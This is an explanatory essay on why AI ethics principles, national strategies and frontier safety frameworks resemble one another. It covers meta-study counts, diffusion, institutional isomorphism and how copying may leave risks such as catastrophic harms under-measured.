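# Why AI risk frameworks copy one another and what that does to neglected risks

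## AI principles, risk frameworks and what copying means

AI governance is the laws, standards, policies and voluntary promises through which governments and organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it consists of documents without legal force, and companies, governments, professional bodies and charities have published hundreds of these since about 2016. Some state values that AI systems should respect, while others list harms that AI might cause and describe what an organisation will do to prevent them.

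Many AI principles and risk frameworks name the same few concerns, and some share whole sentences. Their writers may have looked at the same technology and separately reached the same conclusions, or later writers may have copied earlier documents. If they copied, a risk missing from the early lists could stay missing for years.

### The kinds of document

An AI principles document states values or rules for AI, such as fairness or transparency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted a well-known one in May 2019, with five values and a few sentences on each. In *Global AI Ethics Documents*, Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022) point out that such documents, unlike academic papers on the same subjects, often represent the official view of the organisation behind them.

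National AI strategies are broader, covering funding and industry as well as ethics. Canada's 2017 strategy put 125 million Canadian dollars into research and training researchers. The earlier surveys that Schiff and colleagues list include a 2018 review of 18 such strategies, which looked at industrial policy, talent, data, inclusion and ethics.

A risk taxonomy sorts harms into categories but does not prescribe any action. One widely used taxonomy comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects risks from existing lists. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, grouped into seven broad domains and 24 subdomains. The team adapted two earlier taxonomies, testing them on the collected risks and altering them until they fitted.

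Management standards describe procedures for assigning responsibility for an AI system, assessing it and reviewing it later. One such international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, largely leaves each organisation to work out which risks matter in its own case.

Risk frameworks list harms from AI and set out how an organisation will assess and reduce them. Frontier safety frameworks are risk frameworks from the companies that build the most capable AI models, and they deal mainly with severe harms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces one of these thresholds in its comparison *Common Elements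 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Finally, some laws require companies to have such frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". A large developer is one that has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law limits to single incidents of certain kinds that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Other sources use different cut-offs, so a figure about "catastrophic"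 risk is hard to interpret without knowing its cut-off.

### Two waves of writing

Ethics principles came first and frontier safety frameworks followed some seven years later.

- 2016: AI ethics documents begin to appear in numbers.
- 2017–2018: Canada and then many other governments publish national strategies.
- 2019: The OECD adopts its principles. A survey published that year finds 84 sets of ethics guidelines.
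- November 2021: Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, asks whether organisations should go on writing new principles or endorse existing ones.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this type. Four more join later.
- 2025: The number of companies with a frontier safety framework more than doubles, to at least 12, by the count of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*.
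- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

Documents in the later wave also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists versions of Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 3.4, so a comparison between two companies holds only for the versions compared.

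### Four things that copying can mean

People who complain that AI documents copy one another may have quite different things in mind. An invented example helps to separate them.

Suppose a hospital group called Northfield publishes one page on its use of AI. The page has two headings, "Privacy" and "Unfair treatment". Each heading is followed by three lines in a fixed order: what could go wrong, who is responsible, and what the hospital does about it. One line reads, "The system may give worse advice to some patients than to others." In another, Northfield commits to testing every system on different patient groups twice a year. Later, a second hospital group, Eastmoor, publishes its own page.

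| What the two pages share | What Eastmoor publishes | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The sentence about worse advice, unchanged | Eastmoor puts it under "Quality of care" and tests nothing |
| Categories | The headings "Privacy" and "Unfair treatment", and no others | Every sentence is Eastmoor's own, in a different layout |
| Structure | The same three lines under each heading | The headings are "Power cuts" and "Staff training" |
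| Measures | A promise to test on patient groups twice a year | The promise stands in a paragraph about accuracy, with no list of risks |

Any of the four can occur without the others, and the evidence for each is different. Software can find shared sentences in seconds, but identifying shared categories takes judgement, because two lists may use the same label for different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one list refers to a model leaking personal details from its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. A researcher who matched headings would count these as one shared concern.

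Senate Bill 53 lists ten topics that a framework has to address, from thresholds to the security of unreleased models, so companies that work through the list will produce documents with a similar structure even if none of them has read a competitor's. Companies can also agree more widely on which measures to take than on when to take them. METR found that all 12 company frameworks it compared in December 2025 included safeguards on deployed models, while nine contained capability thresholds.

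For neglected risks, shared categories probably matter more than shared wording or layout. A framework that copies another's list of risks tends to leave out the same risks, while copying a sentence or a layout does little to determine which risks are covered.

### Diffusion and template borrowing

Readers can see that two documents resemble each other, but diffusion is a claim about why they do. It means that a policy or a wording spread from one adopter to others, so their choices were not independent. The usual definition comes from political science. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect what a government decides. For them, evidence of diffusion has to overturn the null hypothesis that each government decides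 alone.

That hypothesis is worth taking seriously, because governments can change policy at the same time without watching each other. If transport and communication become cheaper, a closed economy costs every country more, and many may open their economies for that reason alone. Similarly, a new AI system that reaches every country in the same month could lead policymakers to write similar AI policies without copying one another.

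Diffusion requires only that one government's choice depend on another's earlier choice, and sometimes that dependence is plain, as when New York followed California on AI law. When California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that New York's governor had found her own state's bill too broad and unspecific, and that amendments in 2026 aligned it with California's law.

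Template borrowing is narrower. It means reusing another document's structure, categories or wording, which often leaves traces. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in the AI guidance that 35 US states and Puerto Rico had issued to schools. TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, offers a template for such guidance. Wyoming used its text word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

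The team also compared the documents by computer and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 50 words contains 41 of them, and the number of separate borrowings must be far lower than 6,239. Citations, by contrast, understate the borrowing. The states cited one another's work 61 times, but the citing state acknowledged taking something specific in only eight cases, as when Wisconsin presented material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 citations only pointed readers to the work.

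Some similarities in this sample can be explained without a shared template. Data privacy came up in 97% of the documents, and Memon and colleagues suggest this is because federal laws on pupils' privacy already exist and states can easily cite them.

Borrowed text is good evidence of diffusion, but diffusion can also happen without it. A company may read a rival's framework, adopt its idea of capability thresholds, and write its own version from scratch. Frontier developers can also draw on templates, such as the two example drafts METR offers alongside its index, though METR warns that these are illustrative and not recommendations.

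### What makes a risk neglected

A risk is neglected if it gets less attention than its estimated probability and severity justify. A risk can be rarely mentioned without being neglected. For example, hardly any AI document discusses meteorites falling on data centres, but this is too unlikely to deserve more attention.

Measuring attention by counting mentions can make a risk look much better covered than it is. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares reports by US state committees with the research literature, counted every risk mentioned, regardless of detail or emphasis, so a passing phrase counted as much as a chapter. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) splits attention into breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that also describe clear measures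 against it, typically in a paragraph or more. Across 684 US federal documents, for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it also described such measures.

A count also depends on which documents the researcher includes. The federal collection mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI but don't specifically address it, so Hung and colleagues caution that little coverage in their data does not prove weak protection.

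Importance is harder to assess because the worst outcomes have no track record from which to estimate a frequency, so we have to rely on expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views in between. Their 272 experts rated how likely and how severe various AI risks were, and how vulnerable different sectors were to them. This is better than one person's hunch, but the experts rated 24 categories from the MIT taxonomy and could not rate a danger outside them. Experts also read the documents whose gaps their ratings might reveal, so they may have stopped worrying about risks that those documents no longer list.

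Putting the two sides together raises a further difficulty, which the arithmetic of Hung and colleagues makes visible. For each risk and each sector they took the experts' vulnerability rating *v*, on a scale from 1 to 5, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the sector's share *s* of the documents that mention the risk:

gap = (*v* − 1)/4 − *s*

If experts rate hospitals' vulnerability to some risk at 4, which converts to 0.75, and 30% of the documents on that risk mention health care, the gap is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. That number is hard to interpret because a vulnerability rating and a share of documents have no common unit, and nothing makes 75% the right share for a sector rated 4. Most gaps are positive whatever governments do, because experts tend to give middling or high ratings and no sector appears in every document. The authors therefore use the scores to rank sectors,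 not to measure the size of any shortfall. Most claims of neglect have the same limit, since it is much easier to show that one risk gets less attention than another of similar weight than to show that it gets too little.

### Two questions

AI documents may resemble one another because experts agree or because organisations copy. If separate groups of experts arrived at the same list, the match is some evidence that the list is sound, but if 20 organisations took it from one predecessor, it carries little more weight than that predecessor's opinion. Copying is not necessarily a fault. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that one company's safety measures do less good when others fail to adopt comparable ones, which is a reason to want some matching. Sociologists use the term "institutional isomorphism" for the way organisations in one field grow alike under pressure from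 law, uncertainty or shared professions.

The other question is whether the resemblance leaves serious risks underweighted, above all catastrophic risks and those from AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Copying could do this through path dependence, where early choices make it hard to change course later even if a better option exists. The omissions might equally have causes unrelated to copying. In 2022, Schiff and colleagues called the discussion of neglected topics relatively underdeveloped and wanted research on whether leaving a topic out of ethics documents leads to a failure to deal with it. The answer may also differ between the two kinds of document. Discrimination in hiring may simply be outside the scope of a frontier safety framework, but leaving it out of a general statement of AI ethics would be a serious omission.

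## What studies of AI ethics guidelines counted

In early 2018 Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard University, felt that she was hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day. She noticed "some recurring vocabulary" as she skimmed them but wondered how similar the documents really were, she recalls in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). Her team and several others tried to find out by counting.

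### How a meta-study works

A meta-study uses other people's documents as its data. The researchers collect as many guidelines as they can find, then read each one and label its passages by theme, which they call coding. For example, a sentence about keeping medical records confidential gets the label "privacy". They then count how many documents contain each label at least once.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, of ETH Zurich, reviewed 84 AI ethics documents in 2019. They started from four web pages that list AI guidelines, searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles", and followed up the references in the documents they found. They applied 3,457 labels to the text, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these 1,180 into 11 principles.

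Counts of this kind don't account for length. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) counts Microsoft's principles, at 75 words, and a guideline from the engineers' association IEEE, at 108,092 words, as one document each.

### The main counts

Jobin and colleagues found five principles in more than half of their 84 documents, but none in all of them. Dotan, who compared five meta-studies, gives the figures as 87% for transparency, 81% for justice and fairness, 71% each for non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility, and 56% for privacy. Beneficence, or doing good, appeared in 49%. Freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity followed, with solidarity last at 7%.

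Hagendorff examined a smaller set of 21 guidelines that he considered internationally relevant. He left out most documents about a single country and most company policies. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. The version published in 2020 covers 22 guidelines and has very similar results.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) grouped 47 separate principles from 36 documents under eight themes. Each document was an official statement by an organisation. Besides the four themes in the table below, the paper found safety and security in 81% of the documents, professional responsibility in 78%, and human control of technology and promotion of human values in 69% each.

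| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% |
| Fairness | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 81% | 97% |
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% |

Two later projects used more documents. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) reported early findings from 88 documents, 50 of them from public bodies, 20 from companies and 18 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) gave the full comparison, scoring each of 112 documents from 25 countries on 25 topics. Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability ranked highest.

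*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022; journal version October 2023) is the largest count, covering 200 documents from 37 countries and from international bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations. The team looked for 17 principles, and the top five were again familiar: transparency, reliability and safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability. Nearly two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, so even this sample mostly reflects what was written in those three years.

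### What moves the numbers

The share of documents that include privacy ranges from 56% to 97% in the table, although the three teams read many of the same documents. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of documents. Jobin and colleagues included texts on fairly narrow subjects, such as a Finnish report on employment and a paper on gender inclusion, which may have little reason to discuss privacy. Fjeld and colleagues excluded documents about a single application of AI, which left general statements that tend to cover all the usual principles.

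How broadly a study defines a theme can matter just as much. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability (whether people can find out why a system reached a decision) as part of transparency. Hagendorff counted the two separately and found transparency in 15 of 21 guidelines and explainability in ten. His table shows seven guidelines with both, so a combined theme would cover 15 + 10 − 7 = 18 guidelines, or 86%, which is almost exactly the figure that Jobin and colleagues got. Combining the two would also move transparency from joint fourth place to first.

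Researchers also set different thresholds for what counts as a mention. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline was so short that it consisted of brief mentions. Schiff and colleagues (2021) scored a topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing, and 2 if the discussion had some substance.

Two people scored every document in that study and spent more than 40 hours settling their differences. Corrêa and colleagues instead had one person make all the final classifications, consulting others in doubtful cases. This keeps the classifications consistent but gives less protection against that person's biases.

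Language also limited which documents each study could count. Jobin and colleagues could include documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Fjeld and colleagues read Chinese and Spanish but not Italian or Greek, and Schiff and colleagues needed an English version. Apart from texts by international organisations, Jobin and colleagues had no documents from Africa or South America.

Corrêa and colleagues read six languages, including Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese, and hoped that a sample more than twice as large would correct this geographic imbalance, but it hardly did. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5% of the documents, and China supplied 5.5%, although Chinese researchers published more papers on AI than American researchers in 2019. The team warns against concluding that these places have no debate about AI ethics. African researchers, for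 example, have written about it in academic papers, which the search excluded.

Following up references may also tilt a sample towards documents that others already cite. Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their 84 documents this way. Guidelines that nobody cites, and that perhaps take an unusual view, are harder to find.

### Companies, governments and NGOs

Counts over a whole sample don't show how documents differ by type of organisation. Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies covered 16.6 of the 25 topics on average, NGOs 15.5 and companies 12. Companies gave relatively high priority to trust and to problems that seem to have a technical fix, such as biased algorithms. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth, while NGOs wrote more about accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI.

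Company documents covered fewer topics than public ones but treated those topics about as fully. Their average score across all 25 topics was lower, at 0.76 against 1.02 for both public bodies and NGOs, but that average includes a zero for each topic a document leaves out. A typical company document earned 25 × 0.76 = 19 points from 12 topics, or about 1.6 points for each topic it covered. A typical public document earned 25.5 points from 16.6 topics, or about 1.5 each. Company documents were also much shorter, at 14 pages on average against 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs.

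About three quarters of the public documents came from processes at least partly open to outsiders, as did about a quarter of the company documents. More than half of the public documents discussed in some detail how a particular law applies to AI, compared with a third of NGO documents and a fifth of company ones. Schiff and colleagues found that documents with little outside participation tended to cover fewer topics, but do not claim that participation is the cause.

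Corrêa and colleagues also found that the most common theme varied by type of organisation: transparency among governments (89.5%), reliability among companies (87.5%) and fairness among NGOs (88.2%). These are small differences in ranking among themes that nearly everyone mentions.

Regional differences in the top five are even smaller. North America and Europe share the same five principles. In Asia, beneficence ranked fifth at 74%, ahead of accountability at 70%, a gap of perhaps one or two documents. So few documents came from Africa or South America that the studies provide little evidence of whether priorities there differ. In a 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues worried that subjects important to poorer countries, such as agriculture and basic infrastructure, would get too little attention if wealthy countries kept leading the discussion.

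### National strategies in 2026

Those studies describe a period that ended before the current generation of AI systems. More recently, Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, identified 95 countries with a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They analysed 74 national strategies available in English, plus those of the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region.

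Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for national AI research, 68 ethical use of AI, 61 building national capacity, and 59 becoming a leader in AI. Only 23 include human rights as a goal. Fewer than 35 refer to human dignity or to diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that governments adopt similar general language but differ on what to do about it.

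Their evidence that strategies are becoming more alike over time is weaker. They added up how often each theme occurred in each year's strategies, but the number of strategies varied from 3 in 2017 to 18 in 2019, so a higher total may only mean that there were more strategies that year. They also counted a country's updated strategy as an additional document, so a government that repeats its own earlier goals adds to the apparent agreement.

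National strategies also vary in how closely they match their regional body's strategy. Those in Africa follow the African Union's closely. Those of EU members match the European Commission's on economic goals and regulation, but give less space to diversity and inclusion.

### One principle, several meanings

Jobin and colleagues found "substantive divergence" in how organisations interpret all 11 principles, why they consider them important, which issues and people they apply them to, and how they propose to put them into practice. People who cite the study often leave this out and report only its other main result, the five shared principles.

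Privacy also means different things in different lists of AI risks. Some guidelines treat it as a person's right to decide what others may know about them. Others barely define it before turning to data security, which means keeping information from people who don't have permission to see it.

Two guidelines can be counted as agreeing on privacy even if they could lead to opposite verdicts on the same hospital, because one means data security and the other means an individual right. Suppose a hospital encrypts its patient records, restricts access to a few employees and then uses the records to train a diagnostic model without asking the patients. It has kept the data secure but violated the patients' right to a say in how their records are used. Another hospital that asks every patient for permission but stores the records on a badly protected server has respected that right and failed on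 security.

Guidelines also define other shared principles differently. Corrêa and colleagues collected each document's wording and found that most guidelines hold developers accountable for an AI system, while some extend this to users or even to the algorithm. One document links fairness to economic opportunities for everyone, and another to the absence of unjust harm. Two definitions of transparency look almost identical, but only one requires audits.

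Organisations may also agree on each principle but disagree about which should give way when two conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that reducing bias may require larger and more varied sets of personal data, while privacy may require giving people more control over their data. A company and a regulator with the same list of principles could therefore make opposite decisions.

This limits what readers can infer about policy from the high percentages. If 97% of documents mention privacy, the next document will probably use the word too, but it is hard to predict whether its writers will ask for consent, encryption or both.

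### Catastrophic risk in the counts

None of these studies was designed to measure catastrophic risk, and none gives a figure tied to a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Several mention existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

| Study | Where a warning about catastrophe would be counted | Result |
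|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | Non-maleficence, along with discrimination, security and bodily harm | No separate count |
| Hagendorff, 2019 | No category of its own; covered in a discussion of omissions | No guideline out of 21 |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | Probably safety and security, or human control of technology | No separate theme |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | A topic called "AGI and existential threats" | Among the six least covered of 25 topics |
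| Corrêa and colleagues, 2022 | A long-term class, or a class for short-term and long-term concerns together | 1.5% long-term, 52% both |
| Faveri and Bhasin, 2026 | No such category in the results | No count |

Hagendorff's zero is the most striking entry, but it is doubtful. He writes that none of the guidelines discusses the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats. But his sample includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which explicitly call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and the OpenAI Charter, which is about AGI. His threshold of a full paragraph does not explain the zero, because he made an exception for very short guidelines and both texts are under 700 words. He may have meant only longer discussions, or only an AGI with hostile intentions, but the zero is not reliable enough to quote as a measurement.

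He suggests that the topic is missing because most of the writers had a background in computer science, where, he says, experts generally considered strong AI rather absurd. That may have explained the omission in 2019, but some of the companies in his sample have since published frontier safety frameworks about severe harms.

Corrêa and colleagues found that only three of their 200 documents (1.5%) focus mainly on long-term problems such as misaligned AGI, but others may also discuss such problems. About half of the sample is in a class that combines short-term and long-term concerns. The team's examples for this class include existential risk, autonomous weapons, environmental damage, job losses and changes to education, so it could contain both a document about retraining workers and one about human extinction. The share that discusses existential risk could therefore be anywhere from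 about 2% to more than half.

The 2021 study by Schiff and colleagues gives better evidence because it checked all 112 documents for AGI and existential threats as a separate topic, so a low score cannot come from a missing category. The scoring may even overstate concern, because a document that raises a risk only to dismiss it still gets points. According to Schiff and colleagues, the documents that discussed AGI and existential threats largely argued that these were uncertain or unrealistic and should not be a current priority. However, the team assigned a topic only where the wording was explicit or unambiguous, so it may have missed indirect references.

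Loss of control is even harder to identify in the counts. Hagendorff found human oversight, control or auditing in 12 of his 21 guidelines, and Fjeld and colleagues found human control of technology in 69% of their documents. These themes cover both a rule that a doctor must be able to overrule a diagnostic program and a warning that people might lose control of a very capable system, so the counts don't distinguish between the two. The studies also don't report a figure for AI agents, which few organisations had reason to write about before 2020.

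Searching for particular words can reveal topics that broad themes hide. Dotan describes a 2019 study by Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, who searched 27 sets of principles for ten terms and related expressions. One of the terms was AGI, which companies mentioned much more often than governments or academic and non-profit bodies did. This is consistent with Schiff and colleagues' findings, since a topic can be rare overall but concentrated in a few companies' documents. An average across all organisations may therefore be a poor guide to what AI developers were thinking about.

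Existential risk was probably a marginal topic in the ethics documents of 2016 to 2019, though nobody has measured how marginal. The studies provide no usable count for catastrophic risks short of extinction.

### Shared vocabulary and independent agreement

The meta-studies show that organisations in many countries use the same vocabulary. Fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability are among the most common principles across studies with different search rules and coding schemes, and in guidelines from both companies and governments.

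These studies cannot establish that the organisations reached their shared vocabulary independently, because they count every document separately. Hagendorff's 21 guidelines include three annual reports by one research institute, AI Now, and two versions of the same IEEE text. He excluded a book because it merely repeated the Asilomar principles, but unacknowledged copying is much harder to detect. Schiff and colleagues (2020) note that the strategies of Australia, India, Mexico, Tunisia and New Zealand all cite those of other countries. India's strategy names five governments that had already published theirs.

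The meta-studies also overlap. At least 18 of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines are among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues analysed. Schiff and colleagues used that collection to check their own for gaps, and Corrêa and colleagues took most of their documents from two existing inventories. When several studies find that privacy is a leading theme, their results match partly because they counted the same documents.

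A count cannot prove that writers copied one another. The 68 strategies that endorse ethical AI would produce the same total whether they came from 68 separate discussions or from a few early texts that later writers reused.

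## Pressures that lead organisations to copy

The theory of institutional isomorphism offers one explanation of why organisations copy one another. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures, besides efficiency, that can make organisations in the same field alike even where the method they share is not the best one. A field is a set of organisations that do related work and deal with one another, such as newspapers together with their suppliers and regulators. Efficiency was the usual explanation for their similarity: organisations with the same task arrive at the same best method, and competition removes the others.

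### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government, a funder or a large customer, and from society's expectations. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) gives the example of an organisation that must adopt certain accounting practices to qualify for state grants.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't understand a technology, or whose goals are unclear, tend to imitate an organisation that seems successful. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a 2009 study by Still and Strang, who followed a leading bank as it looked for practices to adopt. The bank chose to imitate highly prestigious firms and firms it had recruited executives from.

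Normative pressure comes from professions. People with the same training take the same idea of good practice to every employer and exchange ideas through professional networks. Consultants spread ideas too. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) reports that DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went.

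The three pressures often act together. Harrison recounts how DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, a public television station in New York, after the government cut its funding. The station had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington and was also under pressure to copy its competitors. The consultants recommended a more top-down structure, which made the station look like any other broadcaster. Someone who saw only the new organisation chart could not have told which pressure produced it.

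For a document about AI, the three pressures would work roughly as follows.

| Pressure | What goes in | What the organisation does | What text comes out | What evidence would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | A law, a funder's condition or a customer's demand | Answers the requirement point by point | Headings and terms that follow the requirement | The text changes soon after the requirement, and only among organisations subject to it |
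| Mimetic | An unfamiliar technology and a respected organisation that has already responded | Looks up the earlier response and adapts it | Categories or sentences from one earlier document, perhaps with its oddities | Drafts, emails or interviews in which staff name their model |
| Normative | Specialists with similar training, or advisers with many clients | Lets them write down what their profession considers good practice | Professional vocabulary and standard procedures, with no single original | Closer resemblance between organisations that share advisers or hire from each other |

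The theory is famous, but researchers have rarely tested its main prediction, that organisations in a field grow alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that most studies assume this and only a few test it. Those few have had mixed results. In one study of American higher education, the programmes that colleges offered became less alike over time. Another found that public bodies in the United Kingdom largely complied with the pressures on them but converged much less on common practices.

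One problem is that DiMaggio and Powell never specified which features of organisations should become similar. Researchers can therefore choose what to measure, and among dozens of features some will usually match.

### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

The G20's AI principles are an unusually clear case of borrowing because the G20 acknowledged their source. In 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its AI principles, G20 ministers endorsed a set with the same five headings and nearly the same wording. G20 leaders, meeting in Osaka that June, described their principles as "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI". The endorsement gave the OECD's text the support of China, India, Russia and other countries outside the OECD.

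As with Wyoming's school guidance, there is direct evidence that the G20 borrowed from the OECD, but the reason is less clear. Coercion is unlikely because the OECD had no power to compel China. Japan, an OECD member, chaired the G20 that year, and a finished text that many members had already accepted may have been the easiest to agree on. The G20 supported the text's five values but only "took note" of the OECD's recommendations to governments.

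The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread into binding law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act already shared the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" with the OECD's original definition, but it covered only software built with techniques on an attached list. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023. The final Act, adopted in 2024, drops the list and closely follows the revised definition. In both, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". California's Senate Bill 53 also contains that phrase.

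In the Act's preamble, European lawmakers said they wanted a definition of "AI system" close to the work of international organisations, to promote legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance. They gave up their own definition because a company that sells the same product in several places benefits if the term means the same thing in each. They borrowed in order to coordinate, which doesn't fit any of the three pressures very well.

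### Newsrooms after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 presented all news organisations with the same poorly understood technology at once, which makes them a good place to look for mimetic pressure. *Policies in Parallel* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2023) analysed 52 of their AI policies from 12 countries. Of the 33 policies with a known publication date, 29 appeared in 2023. About 90% called for openness about the use of AI and 85% for human supervision. Only 10% mentioned dependence on technology companies, and none mentioned the exploitation of workers who help to train AI.

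Becker and colleagues attribute these similarities largely to isomorphism. They treated a feature as homogeneous if more than 60% of the policies agreed on it, whether by including it or by leaving it out, and almost two thirds of the features met that threshold. This is not clear evidence of copying, because the threshold is low. At least half of the policies must agree on any yes-or-no feature, and if the share of policies with a feature were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, 80% of such features would meet the threshold.

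The team also compared wording. They divided each policy into five-word sequences and calculated a distance between every two policies:

distance = 1 − (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| |*B*|)

Here *A* and *B* are lists of numbers that record which sequences each policy contains. The distance is 0 if two policies contain the same sequences and 1 if they share none. If each policy has 200 different sequences and 20 of them appear in both, the distance is 1 − 20/200 = 0.9.

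The AI policies were less alike than ten general editorial guidelines that the team used as a benchmark. The most common distance was above 0.6 for the AI policies and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the editorial guidelines. Becker and colleagues suggest that the older guidelines have had longer to converge.

These numbers may be unreliable. A distance of 0.5 between two texts of equal length would mean that they share half of their five-word sequences, which is implausibly high for guidelines from different organisations unless they copied wholesale. The team had also machine-translated 31 of the 52 AI policies, which can hide copied wording or create matching phrases that weren't in the originals.

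The evidence about the process is indirect. The policies of the BBC and Bayerischer Rundfunk, a German public broadcaster, were early and widely discussed in the industry, and they lie at the centre of the largest cluster of similar texts. Imitation would produce this pattern, but a typical text can end up at the centre of a cluster even if nobody copied it. In background conversations, some publishers worried about looking amateurish beside their peers if they released a policy too early. They were evidently watching one another, but this doesn't show that they copied one another's policies.

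Becker and colleagues find it simpler to suppose that publishers modelled their policies on each other than that they all started with the same concerns, but they acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause. Isomorphism also means becoming more alike, and showing that requires observations from at least two dates, while theirs come from only one.

A second study, *Guiding the Way* (De-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds, 2024), examined 37 media guidelines from 17 countries and found many of the same themes, including human oversight and disclosure of automated content. Most of the guidelines were North American or European, and the researchers are concerned that this dominance could lead other regions to adopt similar ones, a process known as isomorphism. The study used published guidelines, from which it is easier to tell where a policy comes from than what its writers had read.

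### Financial firms and older rules

Researchers can study copying more directly by asking people where their framework came from. In *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine practitioners from different organisations in the UK financial sector about how they manage AI risk, looking for similarities and differences. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common a practice is, though they can show that it exists.

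In finance, shared rules for managing the risks of mathematical models are also a strong explanation for similar AI frameworks, even without imitation between firms. Banks use these models to decide, for example, who gets a loan, and they already had procedures for checking them and limiting the damage from errors. In May 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm published five principles for managing these risks. Banks that extend the principles to AI will tend to write similar frameworks. The pressure is coercive, but much of it comes from rules about models in general.

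An organisation that inherits a framework also inherits its definition of risk. McGee follows an established standard in defining risk as the effect of an uncertain event on an organisation's business goals. Taken literally, this means that a biased lending model is a risk to the bank because it could lead to a fine, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Harm to rejected applicants counts only if it causes the bank a loss. A firm that adapts such a framework to AI may therefore overlook harms to outsiders without deciding to exclude them.

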